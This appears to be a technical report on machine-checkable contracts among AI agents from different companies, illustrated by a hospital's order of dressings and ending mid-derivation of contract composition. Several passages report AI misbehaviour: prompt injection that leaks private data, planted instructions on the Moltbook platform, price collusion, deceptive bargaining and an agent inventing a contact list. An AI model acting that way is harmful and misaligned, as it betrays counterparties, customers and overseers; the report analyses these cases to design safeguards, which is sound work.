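# Specifying and Composing Contracts Among AI Agents from Different Organisations

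## What an agent contract is and why agents from different organisations need one

An agent contract is a machine-checkable specification of what an AI agent may assume about everything outside it and what it must guarantee as long as those assumptions hold. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have attached such conditions to pieces of code for decades. It is relevant to AI agents because companies have begun to let them place orders, negotiate prices and book transport, and the agent on the other side may belong to another company. Neither company can then inspect or change the other's agent, but they can agree on conditions that a program can check.

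An AI agent, here, is a language model with software that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define it by a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the agent's tools (a database query, an email, a payment), the result goes back to the model, and the loop starts again. An agent can therefore try something else when a step fails, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

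Agents from different organisations sometimes interact by design, as when a business's agent places a purchase order with a supplier's agent (Solomon, 2026, *When AI agents interact*). They can also interact without anyone planning it. A company may build an agent to deal with human customers or suppliers, and one of those people may start using an agent too. Reid and colleagues warn that the company's agent is then part of a larger system that the company does not govern.

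From consultations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, even internally. In dealings between companies, usually only one side has an agent. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with freight carriers for firms such as DHL and Ryder, but the suppliers and carriers still mostly have humans respond. Tasks with an agent on every side would be a small step beyond current practice.

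### An order of medical supplies

Suppose a hospital is running low on sterile dressings. Its ordering agent, which watches the stock, sends an order to a supplier. The supplier's sales agent accepts the order, arranges the packing and hands the parcel to a carrier, whose dispatch agent chooses the van and the route. The three agents are working on one task, but each acts for a different principal.

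Four quantities describe how an order went:

- t_o, the hour at which the order arrives at the supplier
- t_h, the hour at which the supplier hands the parcel to the carrier
- t_d, the hour of delivery to the hospital
- w, the weight of the parcel in kg

Hours are counted from midnight at the start of the order day, so t_d = 34 means ten o'clock the next morning. If the parcel never arrives, t_d = ∞.

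### Three things called a contract

People use the word "contract" for three different things, and this order would involve all of them.

The legal agreement binds the hospital, the supplier and the carrier as organisations. It covers prices, liability and what a late delivery costs. A company that breaks it may have to pay, and so has a reason to keep it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that this incentive does not apply to the agent. The law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a legal person, although the companies behind it may remain liable, and even a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to comply. Compensation also cannot undo every harm, such as the harm caused when a hospital has no dressings.

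The protocol fixes which messages the agents may exchange and in what sequence: an order, a quote, an acceptance, a pickup request and a delivery notice. Google's Agent-to-Agent standard (A2A) supports such exchanges. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes how each agent under A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its identity, network endpoints, the kinds of input and output it handles, authentication requirements and capabilities. The hospital's agent can learn from the supplier's card how to send an order, but not when the parcel will reach the carrier. All three agents could therefore send every message correctly and in the right order, and the dressings could still arrive a week late. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) makes the general point that frameworks using A2A and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting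 agents to tools, specify how an agent executes but not which guarantees must hold.

The agent contract covers what the protocol leaves out. It might require the supplier to hand over the parcel within four hours of an order, provided the order came in by 2 p.m. A program can check that condition against the record of what happened and return a yes or a no. The legal agreement sets the consequences for the supplier if the answer is no. Engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars and aircraft, have separated technical and legal contracts in this way for years. In *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015), a slide on relations between manufacturers and suppliers includes the line "Complement Legal Contracts with Technical Contracts".

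The boundary between a specification and a legal agreement can blur. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, a client and a contractor sign a formal contract, and a program called the Airlock lets the contractor's agent use a tool only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause. Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. When the agent proves that it has confirmed the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases €300 to the agency without asking the family. The specification therefore enforces terms and triggers payment, tasks that would otherwise fall to the legal agreement and an accounts department. A smart contract, by contrast, binds only what happens on a blockchain. The scheme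 handles one agent under one contract, so it does not yet cover a hospital, a supplier and a carrier with a contract each.

Recent authors do not agree on terms. *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses its title phrase mainly for budgets, success criteria and the conditions under which a system shuts an agent down. Song writes of "behavior contracts", each of which covers the end-to-end outcome, a single agent or a handoff between agents. From here on, "agent contract" means the machine-checkable specification, "protocol" means the rules about messages, and "legal agreement" means the binding text.

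### Behaviours, assumptions and guarantees

A behaviour, or trace, is one complete run of the system, recorded as a sequence of states, messages and actions. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, advises modellers to keep only as much detail as their questions require. For questions about deadlines and weight, the four numbers (t_o, t_h, t_d, w) are enough. For example, (9, 12, 27, 8) represents a run in which an order came in at 9 a.m., an 8 kg parcel left the supplier at noon, and the hospital had it at 3 a.m. the next day. A question about who told whom what would need the full record.

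A property is a set of behaviours, namely all those that have some quality of interest. An agent satisfies a property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. The two halves of an agent contract are both properties. The assumption is a condition on everything outside the agent, and the guarantee is what the agent must ensure whenever the assumption holds. Here is one simple set of contracts for the order:

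| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's ordering agent | none | t_o ≤ 14 |
| Supplier's sales agent | t_o ≤ 14 | t_h ≤ t_o + 4 and w ≤ 20 |
| Carrier's dispatch agent | t_h ≤ 18 and w ≤ 20 | t_d ≤ t_h + 16 |

In the run (9, 12, 27, 8), every agent keeps its contract because the carrier had until hour 28 to deliver. In (9, 12, 31, 8), the carrier's agent breaks its contract by delivering three hours late. The delivery in (9, 12, 31, 26) is just as late, but the parcel weighs 26 kg, which violates the carrier's assumption. The carrier's agent is therefore not bound by the deadline, and the supplier is in breach. If the supplier's contract had not limited the weight, no agent would have broken its contract, but the dressings would still have been late.

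An assumption is easily confused with a trigger, the event that sets off an obligation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates them with the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit, and a customer's request is a trigger inside the guarantee. If no customer asks for a refund, the agent has nothing to pay out but is still bound by the rest of its guarantee, whereas if the authorisation data are invalid, the whole guarantee lapses. The same confusion could affect a contract between a hospital and a supplier. If the hospital meant "the hospital has confirmed the delivery address" as a trigger for dispatch, but the supplier got it written as an assumption, a missing confirmation would free the supplier from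 the weight limit as well as from the duty to dispatch.

Guarantees come in two basic forms. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the carrier never accepts a parcel over 20 kg. A finite part of a run can show a violation, such as a van leaving with a 26 kg parcel. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every parcel arrives (t_d < ∞). No finite run can show a violation of this property, because the parcel may still arrive later, however long the hospital has waited.

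Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The parcel arrives eventually" is a liveness property, while "the parcel arrives within 16 hours of handover" is a safety property, because the violation can be observed once 16 hours have passed without a delivery. Every guarantee in the table has this form. This suits organisations that need to detect breaches, but they must choose a specific deadline, and a parcel that comes ten minutes late then counts as a breach like any other.

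### From program code to suppliers to language models

These definitions go back to Floyd and Hoare, who attached logical conditions to pieces of program, stating that if A holds before the code runs, B holds afterwards. Meyer built such preconditions and postconditions into the programming language Eiffel and introduced the word "contract" for them. Incer Romeo, who traces this history, credits Abadi and Lamport with the principle for combining specifications that split responsibility between a component and its surroundings. Designers of embedded systems then needed contracts because their parts came from many companies. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) gives the distributed supply chain as one motive, since each company in the chain has to know exactly what it is responsible for. A manufacturer could give every supplier a contract, let the suppliers work independently,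 and know beforehand that parts which met their contracts would make up a system that met its own. Most recently, researchers have applied contracts to language models. Mao and colleagues gave each agent in a team a list of required inputs and outputs. Bhardwaj's 2026 framework, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) restates in full, lets an agent break a "soft" condition if it recovers within a bounded window. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, used the kind of contract given to suppliers to tell a language model what a robot's controller must do for the components around it.

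The evidence that contracts help language-model agents is encouraging but thin. Mao and colleagues compared a team of software-writing agents with and without their method. On short programming problems, using DeepSeek-V3, failures fell from 112 to 34. On larger programs, using the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, they fell only from 103 to 90. Another language model counted the failures. The method also combines contracts with structured messages and a check at every stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the contracts. One team designed all the agents, which is an easier case than agents from different organisations. A more basic difficulty is that Design by Contract and its successors, as Song notes, assume that the same input gives the same output. A language-model agent given the same order twice may keep its contract the first time and break it the second.

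### Who governs the agents

How much the hospital needs a contract depends on what it could do without one. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a hospital that owned its warehouse and vans could write the instructions for all three agents, read all the logs, test the whole system before use and stop any part of it. Errors can still spread from agent to agent, but whoever finds the cause has the authority to fix it.

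Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or that a mediating party has set. The hospital now has no direct control over two of the three agents. It cannot inspect how the carrier configured its dispatch agent or what that agent is doing. Each company keeps its own logs, which are not linked by default. The hospital cannot test the combined system alone, because it has only its own agent. Once that agent has committed to an order, the hospital can no longer reverse it without the supplier's cooperation or a dispute procedure, both of which move at human speed. A shared framework with two layers replaces direct control. An agreement layer sets out obligations, liability and how to resolve disputes, and an infrastructure layer provides message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney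 to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a common framework.

Open environments lack that framework as well. If the supplier is out of stock and the hospital's agent searches the web for another seller, it may deal with a counterparty without knowing whom it represents, what it is trying to achieve, or whether it is an AI agent at all. Nobody can oblige the seller to disclose anything, and no authority can shut its agent down. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every such counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first. Groups of agents can recover some shared governance by voluntarily adopting common standards, but the registries and reputation systems this would require are still immature.

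The hospital, the supplier and the carrier belong to the federated tier, which is the main setting for the rest of this report. Agent contracts are most useful in this tier. A single owner can fix a mismatch between two agents by changing one of them, and a stranger on the open web has agreed to nothing. Known companies can use the agreement layer to commit each party to a contract, and the infrastructure layer to run the program that checks it. The parties need not be separate firms, since Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority, down to a team, as an organisation. A hospital pharmacy and a hospital warehouse that each run their own agents may also need a contract, first of all to settle whether "delivered" means delivered to the loading dock or to the ward.

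## What the contract must guarantee about combined behaviour

A contract for each agent does not yet tell the hospital what the three agents will do together. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, write the gap as a formula. If P₁, …, Pₙ are the agents' own contracts and G is the property that the whole system should have, then in general

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

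The formula means that every agent can keep its contract while the system lacks the property. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, but one counterexample is enough to prove the formula, and the order for dressings provides several. The parties therefore have to write down G as well. For an order that involves three organisations, G needs at least eight parts. Some are conditions on single runs, some compare runs, and one is a condition on the contracts themselves.

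### Forbidden outcomes, progress and shared limits

The parties first need a list of joint outcomes that must never occur in any run the agents can produce together. In the run (9, 12, 27, 8), every agent kept its contract, and the parcel arrived at 3 a.m. If the hospital's loading dock closes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., the driver leaves the box outside, where rain soaks the sterile packaging. The hospital may close its dock at night, and the carrier may deliver at any hour within its 16, but these two permitted choices together ruin the dressings. This requirement is a safety property because the harm shows in a finite run, when the driver unloads at a closed dock.

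Hyland and colleagues base their approach on harms that require such a combination. Their clearest example is an agent that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages. An instruction hidden in a web page can make that agent send the private data to a stranger. They propose giving the three abilities to separate agents and controlling what passes between them, but concede that the agents may recombine the abilities by delegating tasks to each other. An order that crosses companies already splits abilities this way, so G must forbid the paths that rejoin them.

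Agents that avoid every forbidden outcome may still get nothing done. G must therefore also guarantee progress, meaning that every order the supplier accepts eventually ends in a delivery or in a cancellation that reaches the hospital. Suppose the supplier's agent may not pack until the carrier has booked a van, and the carrier's agent may not book a van until it knows the packed weight. Both agents obey their rules, but each waits for the other (a deadlock), and the hospital runs out of dressings. The supplier would breach the four-hour limit in its contract. The carrier would not be in breach, although its rule caused half the problem, because its 16 hours start only at handover.

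Progress is a liveness property. Every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, a theorem that Clarkson and Schneider (2009) recall in *Hyperproperties*. A specification made only of prohibitions has no liveness requirement, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee that agents will complete their tasks safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing what language-model agents may do. One of them used τ-Bench, a benchmark of agents that carry out transactions with tools. Enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this study, and it did not involve separate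 organisations.

A limit on a shared resource must hold for the agents' combined use. Suppose the hospital's dock has two bays and three carriers serve it, each allowed at most one van there at a time. All three vans arrive at 7 a.m. If nᵢ is the number of vans that carrier i has at the dock, every carrier satisfies nᵢ ≤ 1, but n₁ + n₂ + n₃ = 3 and the limit is 2. The combined limit is again a safety property, but separate whole-number caps that add up to two would shut out at least one carrier. The carriers therefore need a common booking program to allocate the bays. Reid and colleagues recommend that common infrastructure ration, price or cap each agent's use of shared resources in general, because no agent can see the total on its own.

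### Confidentiality

Suppose the hospital wants to hide how many burns patients it has. Its agent may tell the supplier only the total order, 60 boxes, and the carrier only the number going to the main store, 45. The hospital's own porter collects the other 15 for the burns unit. Neither company can work out the burns unit's share alone. If they ever pool their records, they can subtract 45 from 60 to find it, even though the hospital's agent sent only permitted messages.

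The requirement that rules this out is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in computer security: what outsiders see must not depend on the secret. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, state it as a condition on pairs of runs. For all runs σ and σ′ that the system can produce,

if L₀(σ) = L₀(σ′), then L_f(σ) = L_f(σ′)

Here L₀ is the public part of the system's state at the start of a run, and L_f is the public part at the end. If the total number of boxes ordered is public, two days with a total of 60 have the same public start. But if the burns unit needs 15 boxes on one day and 10 on the other, the carrier sees 45 on the first day and 50 on the second, so the public end differs and the condition fails. The condition holds if the carrier takes all 60 boxes to the main store and the hospital divides them inside.

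This condition differs in kind from a deadline, which is a set of permitted runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a set of sets of runs a hyperproperty. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. All the information-flow policies they investigated were hyperproperties.

A smaller secret shows why checking runs one at a time cannot establish confidentiality. Let the secret be whether the hospital has an outbreak, and let the carrier see only whether the hospital's agent requests standard or urgent delivery. The contract permits both requests at any time. Three agents that comply with it might behave as follows:

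| Agent's rule | Possible requests on a normal day | Possible requests in an outbreak | Do they depend on the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always standard | standard | standard | No |
| Urgent only in an outbreak | standard | urgent | Yes |
| Either, at any time | standard or urgent | standard or urgent | No |

An auditor finds a log entry with an outbreak and an urgent request. The second agent would produce that entry, but so would an agent that always asks for urgent delivery and reveals nothing. No test that checks runs one at a time can accept every confidential system and still reject the second agent. Any run could be the only possible run of some system, and that system would satisfy the pair condition because it has no second run to compare. The test must therefore accept every run, including all of the second agent's.

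Two runs are enough to expose that agent, one from a normal day and one from an outbreak with the same public facts. The hospital can produce such pairs itself by running its agent twice on the same order and changing only the secret. It then compares everything the supplier and the carrier would together see in each run. Any difference shows that confidentiality is violated, but a match rules out a leak only for the pair tested. A monitor of live orders has to keep earlier runs for comparison. Tools for this exist, such as RVHyper, which *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) cites.

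An example from Incer and colleagues also shows a limit of the pair condition. A circuit has a public input, a secret input and an output, and a rule requires the output to equal the public input. One version of the circuit can produce only two runs: all three values are 1, or all three are 0. This version satisfies the rule, yet anyone who sees the output learns the secret. The pair condition does not rule this out, because no two runs share a public input. The hospital has the same problem if its total order rises whenever it has an outbreak. In both cases the public facts already reveal the secret, so a rule about what the agents do with the secret cannot hide it.

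#### How refinement can destroy confidentiality

When engineers replace part of a system, they normally rely on refinement to keep the system correct, which means the new part does only what the old specification allowed. Such a replacement cannot break a property of single runs, because removing possible runs never adds a bad one, but it can break confidentiality.

The third agent in the table may make either request whatever the secret is, so the possible requests reveal nothing. Its rule permits every run of the second agent, so the second agent is a valid refinement by the usual test, yet it reveals the outbreak. In Clarkson and Schneider's more abstract version, a system freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and one of its refinements always outputs the secret bit. If a contract leaves any choice open, such as the wording of a message or the delivery slot, a later version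 of an agent could use that choice to reveal a secret without violating any rule about single runs.

Some forms of confidentiality survive refinement. The pair condition is one of them, because deleting runs cannot create a conflicting pair. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for a class of hyperproperties that includes it. But the pair condition is also stricter, and it rejects the third agent from the start because that agent may make different requests given the same public facts. Language-model agents will often fail it because they may word the same request differently each time. To meet the condition, the hospital could have ordinary code fill in the fields that outsiders see, using only public data, and keep the model's free text inside the hospital.

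#### Contracts about sets of runs

An ordinary agent contract cannot express the pair condition, because its assumption and guarantee are both sets of single runs. Incer and colleagues instead define a hypercontract, which consists of a set of permitted environments and a set of permitted whole systems. An agent meets the hypercontract if it forms a permitted system when combined with any permitted environment. For the hospital's agent, the permitted environments might be all suppliers and carriers that keep to the agreed message fields, and the permitted systems might be all those in which what these companies see depends only on public data. They work through the theory on a small digital circuit. Nobody can enumerate a language-model agent's runs as one can for such a circuit, so the hospital can use the hypercontract to decide what to test, but not to prove that its agent complies.

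Averages raise the same problem. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, since one slow response is acceptable if the others are fast enough. A limit on the mean within each run is an ordinary property of single runs. If the hospital wants deliveries to take 12 hours on average, it can define a run as a month of orders, and a program can then check the average from one record.

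### Breach, blame and replacement

One party's breach can release another from its contract, as with the 26 kg parcel. The carrier's agent may then put the parcel on a shelf and tell nobody. The hospital is still waiting two days later, although only the supplier has broken a contract.

G should therefore limit the damage from one party's breach. For each agent i, the parties agree on a fallback condition Fᵢ that must hold whatever agent i does, as long as the others keep their contracts. For the supplier, this condition could be that the hospital learns within an hour of handover if its parcel will not come on time. The carrier then needs to make a second, weaker promise, with no weight assumption, to either accept the parcel with the normal deadline or refuse it and notify the hospital within the hour. Time limits like these make this guarantee a safety property.

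After a failure, the parties also need to know who broke the contract. Suppose an order arrives at hour 9 and the dressings reach the hospital at hour 31. The supplier's log puts the handover at hour 12, when a worker set the parcel on the ramp. The carrier's log puts it at hour 15, when a driver scanned the parcel. The supplier had until hour 13 to hand over the parcel, and the carrier had 16 hours from handover to deliver it, so each company met its deadline according to its own log. One of them is in breach whichever handover time is right, but the parties cannot tell which from the records.

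To make it possible to identify who is at fault from the records, any two runs that leave the same records must have the same party or parties at fault. This is a condition on pairs of runs, so it is also a hyperproperty. It is in tension with confidentiality, because the records must distinguish runs with different culprits while runs with different secrets must look alike. The parties have to consider both requirements when they decide what the common record contains, and they have to decide this before they agree on any rules of blame.

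Better records do not help if nobody broke a contract. Reid and colleagues describe cases of diffuse causation, in which no single step was decisive because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. In contract terms, every Pᵢ held but G failed, so the contracts were too weak and must be amended.

Companies also need the freedom to replace an agent without renegotiating everything. If the carrier replaces its agent with any other that satisfies its contract, G should still hold. Suppose the carrier's old agent always texted the hospital half an hour before a delivery, although no contract mentioned it, and the hospital's agent relied on the text to call a porter to the dock. The carrier then installs a new agent that never texts. The parcel arrives on time, but nobody is at the dock. The driver takes it back to the depot for another attempt, even though no agent has broken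 a written rule.

The contracts themselves must meet this requirement, because it covers every agent that could satisfy them, including agents nobody has built yet. Testing the three current agents cannot establish it, and may even hide the problem, because those agents will show all the behaviour the system relies on, including any that the contracts don't require. For confidentiality, the parties must either state the requirement in a form that refinement preserves or test again after each replacement. A new agent may also run on the same model as the supplier's, and the two may then start to fail together.

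### People who are not parties

The hospital's new booking program lets two vans into the bays, and the third waits in the street, in the lane that ambulances use. This breaks none of the contracts, but it could delay a patient who is not a party to any of them.

G must therefore list harms to outsiders that no run may cause. The rule about the ambulance lane is a safety property, but a false assumption releases an agent from its guarantee, so the carrier could claim that a late or overweight parcel freed it from the rule. Duties to outsiders should hold without any assumption about the other parties, and the parties should not be able to waive them by mutual consent.

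Consent is a particular problem when the parties gain from the harm. If several suppliers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the suppliers profit at the hospitals' expense. High prices alone do not prove that the agents colluded, because costs may have risen. Whether they colluded depends on how each agent would have responded to a rival's price cut, which a run without price cuts does not show. A ban on this kind of collusion is therefore a hyperproperty, whereas a ban on suppliers' agents discussing prices is an ordinary safety property.

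### Evidence that acceptable agents fail together

The hypothetical failures above show that such cases are possible. Their frequency is harder to establish because the studies that Reid and colleagues gather vary in how closely they resemble a task shared by several companies.

Simulations isolate the mechanism most cleanly. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents share a renewable resource in scenarios about fishing, grazing and pollution. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model agents in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level. Ren and colleagues observed agents bargaining in bad faith in simulated trading and investment. However, the researchers chose the agents' instructions and options, so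 the results do not measure how often such behaviour would occur in real companies, where managers monitor spending.

Other studies tested working systems that had one designer. Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly one in three multi-agent system failures to miscoordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for clarification. Mireshghallah and colleagues asked models to summarise meetings among several parties and found that they leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, even with explicit privacy instructions. Agents from separate organisations should, if anything, coordinate worse because they were not built to work together, but neither study measured this.

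One field example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file then took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list, and each lost more than eight hours of working time. The first step was an error, but the later ones were sensible inferences from a real file, and many of them would have passed a check of each agent's reasoning against what it could see. However, one organisation ran the whole experiment, and the only harm was wasted time.

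Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, comes closer to the case of many principals. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 posts there in 72 hours that were written to plant instructions in the agents reading them, 60 of them duplicates from a single actor. These posts are field evidence of attempts to spread a compromise from one party's agent to others', though the count does not show how many succeeded.

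The best field evidence on separate firms predates language-model agents. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no channel for communicating, yet where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after adoption, according to the figure Reid and colleagues quote. Drivers paid more, even though each station was running a program to adjust its own prices, which is permissible on its own.

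GovSim has no real stakes, the AI Village has no separate owners, Moltbook has no count of successes, and the petrol stations involved no language models. These gaps are largely to be expected while companies rarely connect their agents on purpose. The mechanism of joint failure is well supported, but a company cannot yet estimate how likely such failure is in its own supply chain.

### Do incentives belong in the contract?

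A contract can forbid agents to collude or to claim they have finished a job when they have not, but neither clause gives anyone a reason to comply. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts joint failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. How much a written rule helps depends on those incentives. A clear rule nearly solves the problem when the parties want the same outcome, as with the closed dock. When one party would gain by breaking the rule, the rule works only if something makes the breach unprofitable.

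A rough condition for compliance is p × F > g, where g is the gain from a breach, p the probability of detection and F the penalty. Suppose a carrier earns €40 by giving the hospital's place in the van to a better-paying customer. A late delivery is easy to detect, so with p = 0.95 any penalty above about €42 is enough. Now suppose a supplier gains €10,000 from prices that its agent and its rivals' agents have silently learned to match. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed €200,000. The agent contract defines the breach and its monitor can raise p, but neither the definition nor the monitor sets F.

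A specification can include the penalty, as in the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, which pays the contractor on proof of the work. This works for events that a program can verify, such as a late delivery. Some of those events need no incentive because a program can block them. For example, a booking program can limit a carrier's agent to two bays. Breaches that the program cannot detect are harder to handle. A payment rule cannot reduce the fee for silent collusion or an exaggerated claim of urgency if no record distinguishes them from honest conduct.

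Voluntary restraint is a weak substitute for enforced limits. Reid and colleagues argue that the shared framework must enforce them, because an organisation whose agents spare a shared resource soon loses out to others whose agents do not. Companies usually benefit when the agents they deploy collude, so they have little reason to monitor themselves unless the framework compels them.

Recent proposals for governing groups of agents treat incentives separately from checking. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes incentives part of the design of the market where agents deal with each other, and treats the safety of individual agents, monitoring and regulation as three other layers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* lists liability rules, insurance and procurement standards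 as ways to encourage cooperation, separately from monitoring and reporting. Neither offers evidence that this division works, but the inequality gives a reason for it. The right size of F depends on g and p, which change with prices and the quality of monitoring, while the definition of a late delivery can stay the same for years. A company that wrote penalties into every agent contract would have to revise those contracts each time the market changed.

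Another weakness of penalties is that they fall on the principal, not the agent. The principal can respond by choosing a better agent or instructing it more carefully, but Reid and colleagues warn that the agent may still bargain deceptively at run time without being told to. When breaking a promise would be damaging and hard to reverse, the hospital should want a program that blocks the action, and use penalties for what the program cannot stop.

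## Composing contracts from assumptions and guarantees

Composition computes the contract of a whole system from the contracts of its agents. Before placing an order, the hospital can use composition to check whether the supplier's and the carrier's promises together guarantee the delivery it needs.

Suppose the hospital has found one wet box too many outside its closed dock. It now wants every order it places by noon to arrive by 10 p.m., when the dock closes. The supplier and the carrier offer tighter contracts than before:

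| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales agent | t_o ≤ 12 | t_h ≤ t_o + 4 and w ≤ 20 |
| Carrier's dispatch agent | t_h ≤ 17 and w ≤ 20 | t_d ≤ t_h + 6 |

Neither contract connects the order time to the delivery time, which is all the hospital wants to know.

### Contracts as pairs of sets

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) treats both agents and properties as sets of behaviours. An agent M is the set of runs that can occur when it takes part. The supplier's agent does not decide when the order arrives or when the van reaches the hospital, so its set contains runs with every value of t_o and t_d. A run of a system that combines agents M₁ and M₂ must be possible for both, so the system is M₁ ∩ M₂.

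A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of runs that meet the assumption and G the set that meet the guarantee. An agent M implements the contract if all of its runs that lie in A also lie in G:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

This is the same as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of runs outside A. Replacing G with the larger set G ∪ ¬A puts the contract in saturated form. The supplier's saturated guarantee contains every run with t_o > 12 and every run with t_o ≤ 12 in which a parcel of at most 20 kg leaves on time.

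Saturation gives every contract a standard form without changing what an agent must do. Suppose the supplier's engineer writes the guarantee as in the table, and the hospital's engineer writes "t_o ≤ 12 and t_h ≤ t_o + 4 and w ≤ 20". The second guarantee defines a smaller set, so a program comparing the two would report a disagreement. After saturation the sets are identical. The formulas below are for saturated contracts, although the tables keep the short form.

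One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, C′ ⪯ C if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. If a carrier accepts parcels until hour 18 and delivers within five hours, its contract refines the one in the table. If it delivers within five hours but stops accepting parcels at hour 15, its contract is not a refinement, because it assumes more, even though delivery is faster.

### Several requirements on one agent

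A carrier may have more than one obligation. Suppose it also sends parcels of up to 5 kg by motorcycle, at any time of day, and delivers them within three hours. This second requirement assumes w ≤ 5 and guarantees t_d ≤ t_h + 3. Conjunction joins the two requirements:

C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

The carrier's agent must satisfy both guarantees, but each applies only when its assumption holds. The combined assumption is the union of the two, because a supplier that meets either one is using the carrier properly. A 4 kg parcel handed over at hour 19 is too late for the van, but the motorcycle must still deliver it by hour 22.

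The union of the assumptions can allow too many environments. Benveniste and colleagues point out that conjunction treats every environment as legal when the two requirements concern entirely different variables. If the requirements are only meant to apply together, the parties can instead use merging, which assumes A₁ ∩ A₂ and guarantees both G₁ and G₂.

### Composing different agents

The supplier and the carrier must each keep their own guarantee, so the guarantee of the system they form is G₁ ∩ G₂. The system's assumption is harder to find, for a reason that *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* explains. If two agents did not interact, the outside world would have to meet both assumptions, A₁ ∩ A₂. But the supplier is part of the carrier's environment, and its guarantee that w ≤ 20 already meets the carrier's assumption about weight, so the hospital does not have to meet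 that assumption.

The system should therefore assume as little as possible, which means that A should be as large as possible. Benveniste and colleagues impose two conditions on it:

A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂

Under the first condition, the outside world and the carrier together must give the supplier what it assumes. The second does the same for the carrier. By the first condition, every run in A must lie in A₁ or outside G₂, and by the second it must lie in A₂ or outside G₁. The largest set that meets both is

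A = (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂) ∩ (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁)

Multiplying this out gives four pieces: A₁ ∩ A₂, A₁ ∩ ¬G₁, A₂ ∩ ¬G₂ and ¬G₁ ∩ ¬G₂. An agent can break its contract only while its assumption holds, so in a saturated contract ¬G₁ lies entirely inside A₁, and A₁ ∩ ¬G₁ is simply ¬G₁. Likewise, A₂ ∩ ¬G₂ is ¬G₂. The pieces add up to the composition formula:

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) adds to the assumption all the runs in which the supplier or the carrier breaks its contract, because the hospital is not at fault in those runs. Incer (2024), in *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products*, writes the same set as an implication, which is easier to read: if both agents keep their guarantees, then both of their assumptions hold. The hospital only has to ensure that this implication holds.

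According to Incer, the formula's inventors constructed it from intuition, but it also follows from a principle that Abadi and Lamport stated in the early 1990s. The system's contract is the strictest one that meets two requirements. First, if the agents keep their own contracts, the system they form must keep its contract. Second, the outside world combined with either agent must be a proper environment for the other.

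### Calculating the delivery time

The composed contract still mentions t_h and w, which the hospital neither sees nor controls. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* removes such internal variables differently from each half of the contract. The assumption keeps only the order times that are acceptable for every value of t_h and w, while the guarantee keeps every delivery time that is possible for some value of them.

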